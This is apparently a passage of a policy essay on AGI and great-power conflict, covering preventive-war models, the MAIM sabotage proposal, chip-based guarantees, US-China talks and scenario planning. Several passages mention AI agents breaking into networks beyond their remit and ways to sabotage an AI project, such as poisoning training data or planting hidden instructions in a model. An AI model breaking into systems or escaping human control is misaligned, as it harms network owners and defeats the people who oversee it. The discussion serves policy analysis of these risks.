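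Materials and energy set limits too, and plenty of one resource can't always make up for a shortage of another. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But China builds far more ships than the United States, so an American discovery in naval warfare could produce the −8 in the earlier example, with China fielding the weapon first.

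Testing, training and official approval follow production. Pruet and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, who compares an army that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, take seriously the argument that automated research could produce new weapons before enemies had time to adapt. They note that supporters cite the 1991 Gulf War, but find that sudden "wonderweapons" have been rare, and count the tank, stealth and early spy satellites among the few possible examples. Even some of these took years to matter. The stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad in 1991 had first flown in 1981, so the United States had gradually acquired a technology that Iraq faced all at once.

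Many of these limits don't apply to software. A state can use a new hacking tool within hours, so a four-month lead in cyber skills could give it four months of advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe another advantage that needs no factory, which is planning further ahead than an opponent. Some plans look good for several steps and then fail, such as a change of supply route that leaves an army without fuel a week later. If one side's AI can reliably look ten steps ahead and the other's only eight, the first side can set traps that the other won't see. A small improvement in AI might then suddenly make an army much more capable. This argument is more convincing for chess than for war, given the limits on prediction that Fearon and Geist describe.

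### Could AGI loosen the limits?

AGI could also speed up the physical half of the programme by designing weapons with fewer parts, replacing some tests with simulations, planning factories and running robots. Negele and colleagues expect that advanced AI could let a state field more and better-equipped forces from the same resources. If AI also halved the five years of building and testing in the ten-year programme above, the total would fall to three years.

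In Germany, a discovery once removed a physical limit. The country had relied on imported saltpetre to make explosives until Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. He demonstrated the process in 1909, and the first large plant opened in 1913. Four years was fast, but it would have given an alert rival plenty of time to respond.

Robots are improving, although the evidence is uneven. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, robots have a success rate of only 12 per cent on real-world tasks. Negele and colleagues warn that impressive demonstrations often depend on a hidden human operator. Yet in November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Sorting parts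 in a tidy factory is much easier than most physical work. Even there, if errors were independent, a robot with that success rate would sort 50 parts without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time.

The AI industry is better evidence that factories can grow quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. An arms industry growing at that rate would increase its output more than fifteenfold in three years. But chipmakers had customers with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend and were expanding an existing industry. A government that waited for AGI before ordering machine tools, explosives and shipyards would start from a much earlier stage.

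### What would vindicate each position?

Each of the broad positions on AGI fits a different combination of lead, pace and conversion time:

| Position | Lead | Pace of AI progress | Conversion into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| War stays much the same | Could be large | Could be fast | Takes years for everyone |
| Existing theory needs extending | Small, because rivals keep up | Fast | Gets faster for both sides |
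| New theory is needed | Large and growing | Feeds on itself | Takes the leader months and its rivals years |

Weisiger's scepticism could therefore be justified even if AI progressed very rapidly, as long as armies still had to build, test and train at something like the old speed. If conversion became faster on both sides, rivals would have less warning and would need to update their plans more often, but they could still deter each other. The case for new theory requires a fast pace, a lead that rivals can't eliminate by copying, and a leader that solves its industrial problems much sooner than anyone else. An AI that escaped human control would support that case even without these conditions.

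In late 2026 the American lead is probably less than a year, AI progress has perhaps doubled in speed, and most weapons still take years to field. This supports the sceptics on ships, aircraft and missiles. Cyber conflict is closer to the middle row, because both attackers and defenders can use new models almost immediately. Nobody has good figures for how much AI shortens the time from designing a weapon to having a unit trained to use it, but governments could start collecting them now. They could give the same modest project, such as a new surveillance drone, to one team with AI and one without, and time each until soldiers can use the result.

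## Would fear of a rival's AGI lead to war?

If a country needs years to turn its AI into weapons, a worried rival has that long to attack first. No government has admitted to a preventive attack on an AI project, so the debate relies on theory, older cases and guesses about what leaders believe.

### Why promises fail

The humans in Goldstein's model couldn't rely on promises from an AI that kept growing stronger. James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) supplied that model, called this a commitment problem. A state faces the same problem with any rising rival. Fearon pointed out that a declining state may fight now even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it expects to have to accept a much worse peace later.

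In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small loss with concessions, but if a lot of power shifts at once, even conceding everything today may not be enough.

A simple model shows how this works. Two states disagree about a stake worth 1, and the declining state attacks if

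*p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p₂ − c)*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are its chances of winning now and later, *c* is the lasting cost of war as a share of the stake, and *d* is the weight it gives to the future. The left-hand side is the value of fighting now. The right-hand side is the best peace its rival can credibly offer, which is the whole stake today and, later, only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then.

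Suppose the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now (*p₁* = 0.6) and cares mostly about the future (*d* = 0.9). These numbers are invented, like the others in the table.

| Chance of winning later (*p₂*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Value of attacking now | Value of the best credible peace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 | Attack |
| 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | Hold back |
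| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Hold back |

When the expected losses from war are small, the state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 54 per cent. That drop of six points seems far too small to start a war, and real states often tolerate larger ones. The most likely reason is that a war between great powers causes losses worth much more than a tenth of what they are fighting over. If the losses exceed half the value of the stake, as they easily could with nuclear retaliation, the state in the model does not attack, however far it expects its chance of winning to fall.

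The model treats each country as a single decision-maker that cares only about average outcomes. It also assumes that power shifts only once, that a war settles the matter for good, and that the rival would give up everything today to avoid one. Few rivals would concede that much, which makes war more likely than the model implies. But the model also leaves out the option of waiting for better intelligence, and most attacks on an AI project would only delay it, both of which make war less likely.

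The most important assumption for AGI is that the worst possible peacetime outcome is losing the whole stake. Suppose leaders think living under a rival with AGI would be even worse, and value it at −0.5. Even with war costing 0.55, they would rather fight later than accept that, because fighting later is worth 0.2 − 0.55, or −0.35. The best credible peace is then worth only 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.35, or about −0.2, so they attack now. A country whose nuclear weapons could still destroy its rival's cities has much less reason to expect subjugation, so the security of those weapons matters here too.

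Mueller's three approaches to averting an attack each change one of these terms. Better protection of the rival's project lowers the declining state's chance of winning now. If losses from war would be small and the declining state had a 20 per cent chance of winning later, it would hold back once its chance of winning now fell below 29 per cent. Threats of retaliation increase the losses it would expect from war. Reassurance would work if the rising state could credibly promise it about 45 per cent of the future stake, but the commitment problem is that the rising state can't.

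### Acting on a false belief

All the numbers in the model are the declining state's own estimates. Suppose its leaders think their chance of winning a war will stay at 60 per cent unless the rival's AGI project succeeds, and will then fall to 20 per cent. If the losses from war equal a tenth of the stake, the leaders attack when they think the project has more than about a 14 per cent chance of success. If the real chance is 2 per cent, an overestimate has led them to start a war.

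Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI summarised RAND's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It saw an awkward choice for government advisers, who can either explain how powerful AI might become, which may frighten leaders into attacking, or say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

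In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival is nervous about it. That is hard to do when AI companies are telling investors that AGI will transform everything, and Mueller admits that the US government has a small voice compared with these companies. He also thinks Chinese leaders may see no reason to attack. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

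Leaders can also be wrong about how easily they would win. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often start wars because they think they can win quickly, frequently by using new technology. Germany thought in 1914 that its railways and industry would let it defeat France in time to turn on Russia. The United States expected precision weapons to make the war in Iraq easy in 2003, and Russia probably expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022. AI might encourage the same mistake by seeming to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leadership at the start of a war.

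These examples all come from wars that happened. They leave out leaders who planned a quick victory but decided not to attack, so they can't show how often such plans lead to war. But excitement about AI could lead a government to overestimate both its chances of winning today and its rival's strength tomorrow, and either mistake would give it a reason to attack.

### Is speed the danger or the cure?

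Sarah Kreps, who wrote another chapter of that volume, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She builds on Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, they had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly might be safer than a long period of uncertainty.

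She also thinks AGI could help leaders understand each other. For example, it might simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or whether sanctions would lead to escalation. Governments and companies could build separate simulators with common rules for testing them. If rival leaders saw similar forecasts of a move's effects, they would be less likely to misread the move.

Miles Brundage disagrees about speed, arguing that companies and governments in a race will take risks with safety and that some already do. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. When he wrote in 2025, outside testers often had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part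 of the change.

He expects racing to make several kinds of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Another is an attack by a state that fears its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

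Their forecasts explain some of the disagreement. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave governments uncertain throughout that time. Brundage's forecast is 2027, so he worries more about the lack of time to prepare.

Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being able to see each other's test results and roughly how much computing power they use. Without that information, a faster race would only confuse them sooner. She admits that a state that expects a temporary advantage may be tempted to keep its progress secret, and American companies now keep their best models private for longer than they used to.

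Openness would help most if a rival's fears were exaggerated, but it could make things worse if they were justified. The state in the model knows its future odds exactly and still attacks when they fall to 20 per cent. Clear evidence that the United States was about to pull far ahead might frighten Beijing more than rumours would. Powell's argument is also a reason to avoid speed, because it is harder to compensate the loser along the way when power shifts faster.

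The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Brundage's warning about accidents, but it didn't cause an international crisis, so his expectation of war remains untested. He proposes common safety standards, inspections and penalties for violations, which in extreme cases could include military action by a coalition. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike because the coalition would be enforcing standards that everyone knew in advance. A state could then avoid an attack by complying, which it couldn't do if it were attacked simply for becoming powerful.

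### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for managing this fear is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The paper argues that a country has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence because the rival can dominate everyone else if it controls its AI, and the AI may threaten everyone if the rival loses control. It concludes that other states will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that knowing this should discourage anyone from trying.

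The sabotage would escalate through five stages:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, perhaps by hacking employees' phones or the company's messaging system.
2. Covert sabotage. Hackers or bribed insiders corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developers may not notice.
3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker disables cooling systems or power plants, or deletes code, without much effort to hide it.
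4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They think sabotage is fairly easy and protection very hard. Burying a data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack before the building was finished. No treaty is necessary, because states only have to recognise how vulnerable they are.

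They also claim a standoff is desirable. They doubt a voluntary pause would last, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could check whether rivals had stopped. Satellites could detect an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would be meant to make an attack pointless but might provoke one. Mutual sabotage would delay superintelligence and make loss of control less likely. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections.

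To keep it stable, governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. AI inspectors might examine a project's code and report only whether the project broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets better than a human inspector could.

Oscar Delaney points out in his paper for IAPS that expecting rivals to sabotage each other's AGI projects is different from thinking sabotage is a good way to keep the peace.

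### How good is the nuclear comparison?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM soon after its publication, and Mazarr later developed several of the objections. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to critics, and the IAPS paper collects arguments from both sides.

Unlike a nuclear attack, most progress in AI is hidden from view. Mazarr doubts that a government's intelligence about a rival's project would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. Suppose its spies are watching 20 large training runs, one of which is dangerous. They have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the dangerous run and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly raising the alarm over each of the others. On average, they would raise 0.9 true alarms and 0.95 false ones, so slightly more than half would be false.

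Hendrycks and colleagues reply that companies are easy to spy on and that inspections could reveal what spies miss. But they also want companies to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous models. Security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting a rival's spies in. That seems less plausible now that AI models can break into a well-protected test network for $168.

It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on a recognisable event, but AI improves in small steps, and Delaney notes that a country could enlarge its training runs gradually without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. He replies that ambiguity can deter too, since Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He adds that a state could start with minor sabotage, which would warn its rival and leave time to negotiate.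 The comparison with aircraft isn't wholly convincing, because a pilot knows where the border is. Minor sabotage is a better signal, but only if the victim notices it and works out who was responsible, both of which covert sabotage is designed to prevent.

Mazarr's most important criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Second-strike forces allowed each superpower to wait in a crisis, but under MAIM a state must attack before its rival finishes building superintelligence. Mazarr and his earlier co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project and hurry, because a finished superintelligence might block the attack. Its rival, knowing this, has reason to strike earlier.

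Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want better cyberweapons so that leaders don't have to resort to missiles. But rivals that tolerate everyday hacking might not tolerate an attack on something they consider vital to their future.

Attacking a large country's AI projects would be difficult because there are too many targets. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A developer could also spread its training over many places and keep copies of its models elsewhere, so destroying one building wouldn't erase the project's progress. Delaney answers that computing power is still highly concentrated, and that moving or dispersing it would take time. An attacker might also claim to have planted hidden instructions in a model. If the owner couldn't rule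 that out, it might not dare to use the model in its armed forces.

A delay might be enough for China. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets the American effort back by at least six months. Chinese models trail American ones by perhaps six to nine months, so such a delay could close most of the gap. But the Americans would repair the damage and improve their security, so China would probably have to attack repeatedly, with more risk of discovery each time.

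The criticisms weaken the claim that MAIM is desirable more than the claim that sabotage is likely. States have spied on and sabotaged weapons programmes before, and will presumably do the same to AI projects. But the threat of sabotage may not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat and change its plans, and the leading American companies don't appear to have slowed down for fear of Chinese sabotage.

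Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", begins with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He adds better intelligence gathering, continued investment so that neither country falls far behind, and above all resilience. He admits that the promises alone wouldn't create much trust, but resilience would work even without trust because it would lower an attacker's chance of success. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and at different times in different fields, however, and his plan would be much weaker if the transition were sudden.

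### How likely is an attack?

The Perry World House participants generally thought pre-emptive strikes on data centres were unlikely. But Henry and Shattuck report that the participants saw data centres and power supplies as possible targets in a war that began for another reason, especially if armies came to depend on them.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. This fits the participants' view, since Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI. But it makes strikes on data centres easier to imagine than they were at the time of the conference.

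Older cases support the same conclusion. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but did not do so. States have been more willing to strike weaker targets. These precedents suggest that the United States and China, both nuclear powers, would show restraint towards each other, but that a smaller country with an ambitious AI project would be at greater risk of attack.

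Delaney's estimates cover sabotage as well as war. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay the American effort by at least six months through hacking, sabotage or worse. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work roughly as proposed.

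These probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten points would reduce the result to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 per cent. Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Not all such cases would end in war, because the United States might just move its computers somewhere safer, but 17 per cent is a high chance of a confrontation in which neither side gives way.

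### Can rivals tie their own hands?

If a rising state could make binding commitments, it could avoid a preventive war without giving up its AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore whether AI chips could support such commitments. An extra processor on each chip would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. For example, two countries might set their chips to refuse any training run above an agreed size unless both approved. Aarne and Petrie think such guarantees could help protect states' sovereignty or preserve a balance of power.

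The countries would have to trust the chips, which is hard when each suspects the other of hiding a back door in them. One solution is to give every device two security processors, one from each side, and have it lock if the two disagree. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart. If 1,000 chips had been tampered with, inspectors who examined one in every 1,000 chips at random would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

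This is the most direct answer to the commitment problem, but nobody has built such a system on an international scale, and very large numbers of AI chips already in use lack it. Breaking into a single device might also be enough to copy a powerful model. A country that had become overwhelmingly strong could make new chips without the restrictions, so the guarantees would be most useful if they stopped either side from getting that far ahead.

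### What the new US–China channel could do

Talks are easier to arrange. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement on 26 September, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The United States has continued to tighten its controls on chips and copying despite the talks.

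The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how a crisis channel can help prevent misunderstandings. The superpowers set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet leaders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war between Israel and its neighbours.

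An AI channel could prevent a similar misunderstanding over runaway American agents in a Chinese power company's network if the developer reported the accident to Washington within hours. Beijing would also have to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The wider dialogue could cover dangers both governments want to avoid, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Root finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation when he adds them to his models of the AGI race. The conference participants likewise recommended starting where interests overlap.

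The channel and the dialogue can make a mistaken attack less likely, though they cannot guarantee how the United States would behave if it reached AGI alone. They would help more if the two governments exchanged information before a crisis. Brundage suggests visits to each other's research facilities and advance notice of major new models. Each government could then spend months comparing what the other had told it with what its own spies reported, instead of having to do so during an emergency.

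## How scenario planning works

A defence ministry must approve a budget every year, but strategists may argue for decades about secure retaliation, cyber conflict, AI leads and preventive war. Scenario planning lets officials make decisions before those arguments are settled. The officials describe several plausible futures, assess how each available policy would perform in each, and agree in advance what news would make them change policy.

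### From nuclear war to oil prices

During the Second World War, statisticians helped the Allies improve their tactics. RAND later hoped to plan nuclear war in a similar way, but this went badly at first. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes an early RAND model that gave no weight to pilots' lives and recommended sending a fleet of old turboprop bombers against the Soviet Union without any bombs. The United States didn't have enough fissile material to arm them, so their only purpose was to overwhelm Soviet air defences.

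Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician who joined RAND in 1947, wrote scenarios to give generals "ersatz experience" of nuclear war. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so generals had no relevant experience to draw on. The scenarios were made-up case histories that they could reason from as if the events had happened. Kahn founded his own think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961. According to Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, the armed forces then almost stopped using the method until the 1970s because it was so complex.

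The best-known success of scenario planning came at the oil company Shell, which sent its first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, about two years before Arab producers cut supplies and the price roughly quadrupled. Around the same time, Shell brought in Pierre Wack to get those executives interested. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland came to define Shell's method, which relied on plausible stories about how the world around the company might change. Harvard Business Review (2013) says the two men had envisioned the oil crises of the 1970s "to some extent", but that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction.

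Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, accepted that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) reports his objection that they tend to fail just before a major shift, when an organisation needs them most. A forecaster who has been right for ten years is especially dangerous at that point, because people have learned to trust him. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* makes much the same point about intelligence analysts, who do well when they extend current trends but little better than chance when something new happens.

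### The steps

Practitioners disagree about the details. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another scholar's description of the field as "methodological chaos". Most versions include something like the following steps, which a defence ministry might use to write a ten-year plan:

1. Fix the decision. "What will AGI do to the world?" is too broad to guide anyone. "Should the next ten-year plan assume that AGI changes little?" is better, because planners can tell which facts would alter the answer.
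2. List the driving forces, such as the pace of AI research, the supply of chips, a rival's factories and the mood of voters. Wack separated real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", which have already happened but whose effects haven't arrived yet. His example was heavy monsoon rain at the head of the Ganges, which is certain to reach the cities downstream within days.
3. Pick the forces that are both highly uncertain and highly consequential. Important but predictable forces belong in every scenario, and unimportant ones can be left out. Suppose the ministry picks the size of the leading country's advantage in AI and the speed at which armies can turn AI into usable force.
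4. Build distinct futures. A common method combines the two extremes of each force to make four worlds. Here, two of the four look alike, because even a large lead in AI makes little military difference for years if armies are slow to use it. Merging those two leaves slow diffusion, a narrow lead and a sudden lead. The planners then work backwards from each future and ask how it came about, which is known as backcasting. If they can't find a believable route to one of them, they should drop it.
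5. Test each option against every future, including the ones that make it look bad.
6. Choose indicators that would show which future is arriving, and decide what to do if they change.

The number of scenarios grows quickly as planners add factors. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024) describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield in which five factors produced 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield examined each factor separately, but that can hide how factors interact. For example, most people would rather have 20 years to prepare for AGI than five, but if AI turned out to be easy to control, they might want its benefits sooner.

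Another team started with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. Katzke thinks people can reason unaided about four to six factors at most. The team surveyed experts and used software to reduce the combinations to four clusters. As Katzke points out, the four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. This is awkward for a method meant to avoid depending on forecasts.

### Choosing between plans

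Suppose the ministry can keep its current strategy, rebuild its forces around AGI, or hedge by protecting what it has and funding a few alternatives. The table shows the loss from each option in each future (higher numbers are worse). All the numbers are invented, including the probabilities used to calculate the last column: 80 per cent for slow diffusion, 15 per cent for a narrow lead and 5 per cent for a sudden lead.

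| Option | Slow diffusion | Narrow lead | Sudden lead | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current strategy | 5 | 25 | 80 | 65 | 11.75 |
| Rebuild | 45 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 41.25 |
| Hedge | 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 21 |

An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. If a sudden lead emerges, keeping the current strategy results in a loss of 80. Rebuilding, the best option in that case, would have resulted in a loss of 15, so the regret of keeping the current strategy is 65. A ministry that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should hedge.

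A ministry that wants the lowest expected loss should keep its current strategy, because the disaster is unlikely and hedging is expensive in the likeliest future. How likely would a sudden lead have to be to change that? Call its probability *q* and hold the narrow lead at 15 per cent. The expected losses are then

*8 + 75q* for keeping the current strategy and *20 + 20q* for hedging.

These are equal when *q* is 12/55, or about 22 per cent. Hedging is better above that, and rebuilding is better still above about 45 per cent.

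Neither rule is satisfactory alone. The regret rule ignores probability, so it would recommend hedging even if the chance of a sudden lead were one in a million. In a 2026 RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. They add that the harm from too much caution is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the innovations that never happened. But the expected-loss rule requires probabilities that nobody can defend with much confidence.

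The 22 per cent threshold is more useful than either recommendation, because officials only have to agree on whether the chance of a sudden lead is above or below it. An official who puts that chance at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 15 per cent should both keep the current strategy.

The table may also help the ministry invent a better option. If the ministry found a hedge that cost 10 instead of 20 under slow diffusion, perhaps by choosing measures that were useful anyway, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. Backup power for military bases might be one such measure, since it would also help after an ordinary storm.

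### Two stricter variants

In assumption-based planning, planners start with an existing plan and look for what could make it fail. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed the method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's assumptions had just proved wrong. Planners identify assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan would have to change a lot if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning something that could plausibly happen during the plan's lifetime would make them fail. For each one, they choose signposts to watch, shaping actions to help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions in case it fails.

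For example, a country that keeps most of its nuclear weapons on submarines assumes that nobody can find the submarines. A signpost might be a trial in which its own navy tracks them for weeks. Fitting quieter engines would be a shaping action, and keeping some bombers ready would be a hedge. This method takes less work than imagining whole worlds, and officials can use it with documents they already have. It works less well for assumptions so familiar that nobody thinks to write them down.

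Robust decision making uses computers to search for the conditions under which a plan fails. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND report by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, set out the method. Analysts run a proposed plan through thousands of simulated futures, look for what the failures have in common, improve the plan and repeat. They don't need to agree on how likely each future is until they know which ones matter to the plan.

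A water agency in southern California used the method to test its long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, less of the rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced the water the agency could import. The managers could then concentrate on that combination instead of arguing about climate change in general.

The same approach works on the formula for how long a leader has a new weapon to itself, *L + D₂ − D₁*, where *L* is the leader's research lead, and *D₁* and *D₂* are the times the leader and its rival take to build the weapon and train people to use it. Suppose a country could safely endure a year in which only its rival had the weapon, and analysts test research leads of up to nine months. The country would be in danger only if its building and training also took over three months longer than its rival's. That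 would be a reason to improve its factories before worrying about another month's lead in research.

But water agencies have decades of rainfall records, and no one has comparable data on wars fought with AGI. A simulation that omits the enemy's best countermeasure will omit it from all of its thousands of runs, so the results could look far more thorough than they are.

### Why forecasts of AGI disagree

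According to Sarma and colleagues, some of the disagreement over timelines comes from how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. The two ideas are so similar that the difference between them can't easily explain the whole 69-year gap.

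Forecasters also have different events in mind. A computer scientist may predict when AGI will first exist inside a company, while an economist predicts when it will affect the job market, so both could be right even if their dates are 15 years apart.

Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because people with similar training and the same data still reach different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues trace much of this to three "cruxes", questions whose answers would lead people to revise their forecasts:

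| Crux | Question | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will larger versions of today's systems be enough, or does AGI need new ideas? | Results on problems unlike the training data |
| Diffusion | How quickly would AGI change the economy and society? | Productivity, and use beyond pilot projects |
| Takeoff | How quickly would AI improve after matching people? | The share of AI research that AI does itself |

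Past forecasts don't settle these questions, because people have expected human-level AI too early and underestimated shorter-term progress. One analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. In an experiment between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and skilled general forecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve on certain tests.

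Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve attention rather than build a plan around a single date. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which the United States prepares for without first agreeing on the odds. Planners should look for futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation. They should also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how a certain policy would change when AGI arrives, because officials can't decide what to do from a probability alone.

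This is good advice, but the review is less useful for a defence ministry than for a government as a whole. Its diffusion indicators concern the economy, and a ministry would need to add its own, such as the time between designing a weapon and having the first unit trained to use it. The review also largely assumes that AI keeps progressing and doesn't develop a scenario in which progress stalls, which a ten-year plan should probably consider.

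Language models drafted most of the review's text. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 outlines and directions, then checked and revised the drafts over many rounds. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist, and they checked every citation against its source. The companies that built the models have an interest in how people see AGI. The researchers found no consistent slant in the errors, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Readers can check the survey figures themselves, but they would find it much harder to notice an argument that all three models had left out.

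### Triggers and indicators

The review proposes that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI does more than half of AI research or completes several-week software projects without human help. The second event still seems some way off, since OpenAI's research agents were failing at most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026.

But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses it. Indicators can also go out of date. In early 2026 the review described AI as having limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on its own. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten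 AISI's Zero Energy range.

A trigger can start a review without dictating the result. It would help to decide beforehand who attends, how soon they meet and which plans they have ready, since a committee that starts from nothing may take longer to act than the rival. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, makes a similar distinction for a government-run project. She would require technical staff to report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows any ability on an agreed list. The threshold for a report would be well below the one for a mandatory pause.

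Her model for urgent reports is CRITIC, an American system for sending warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

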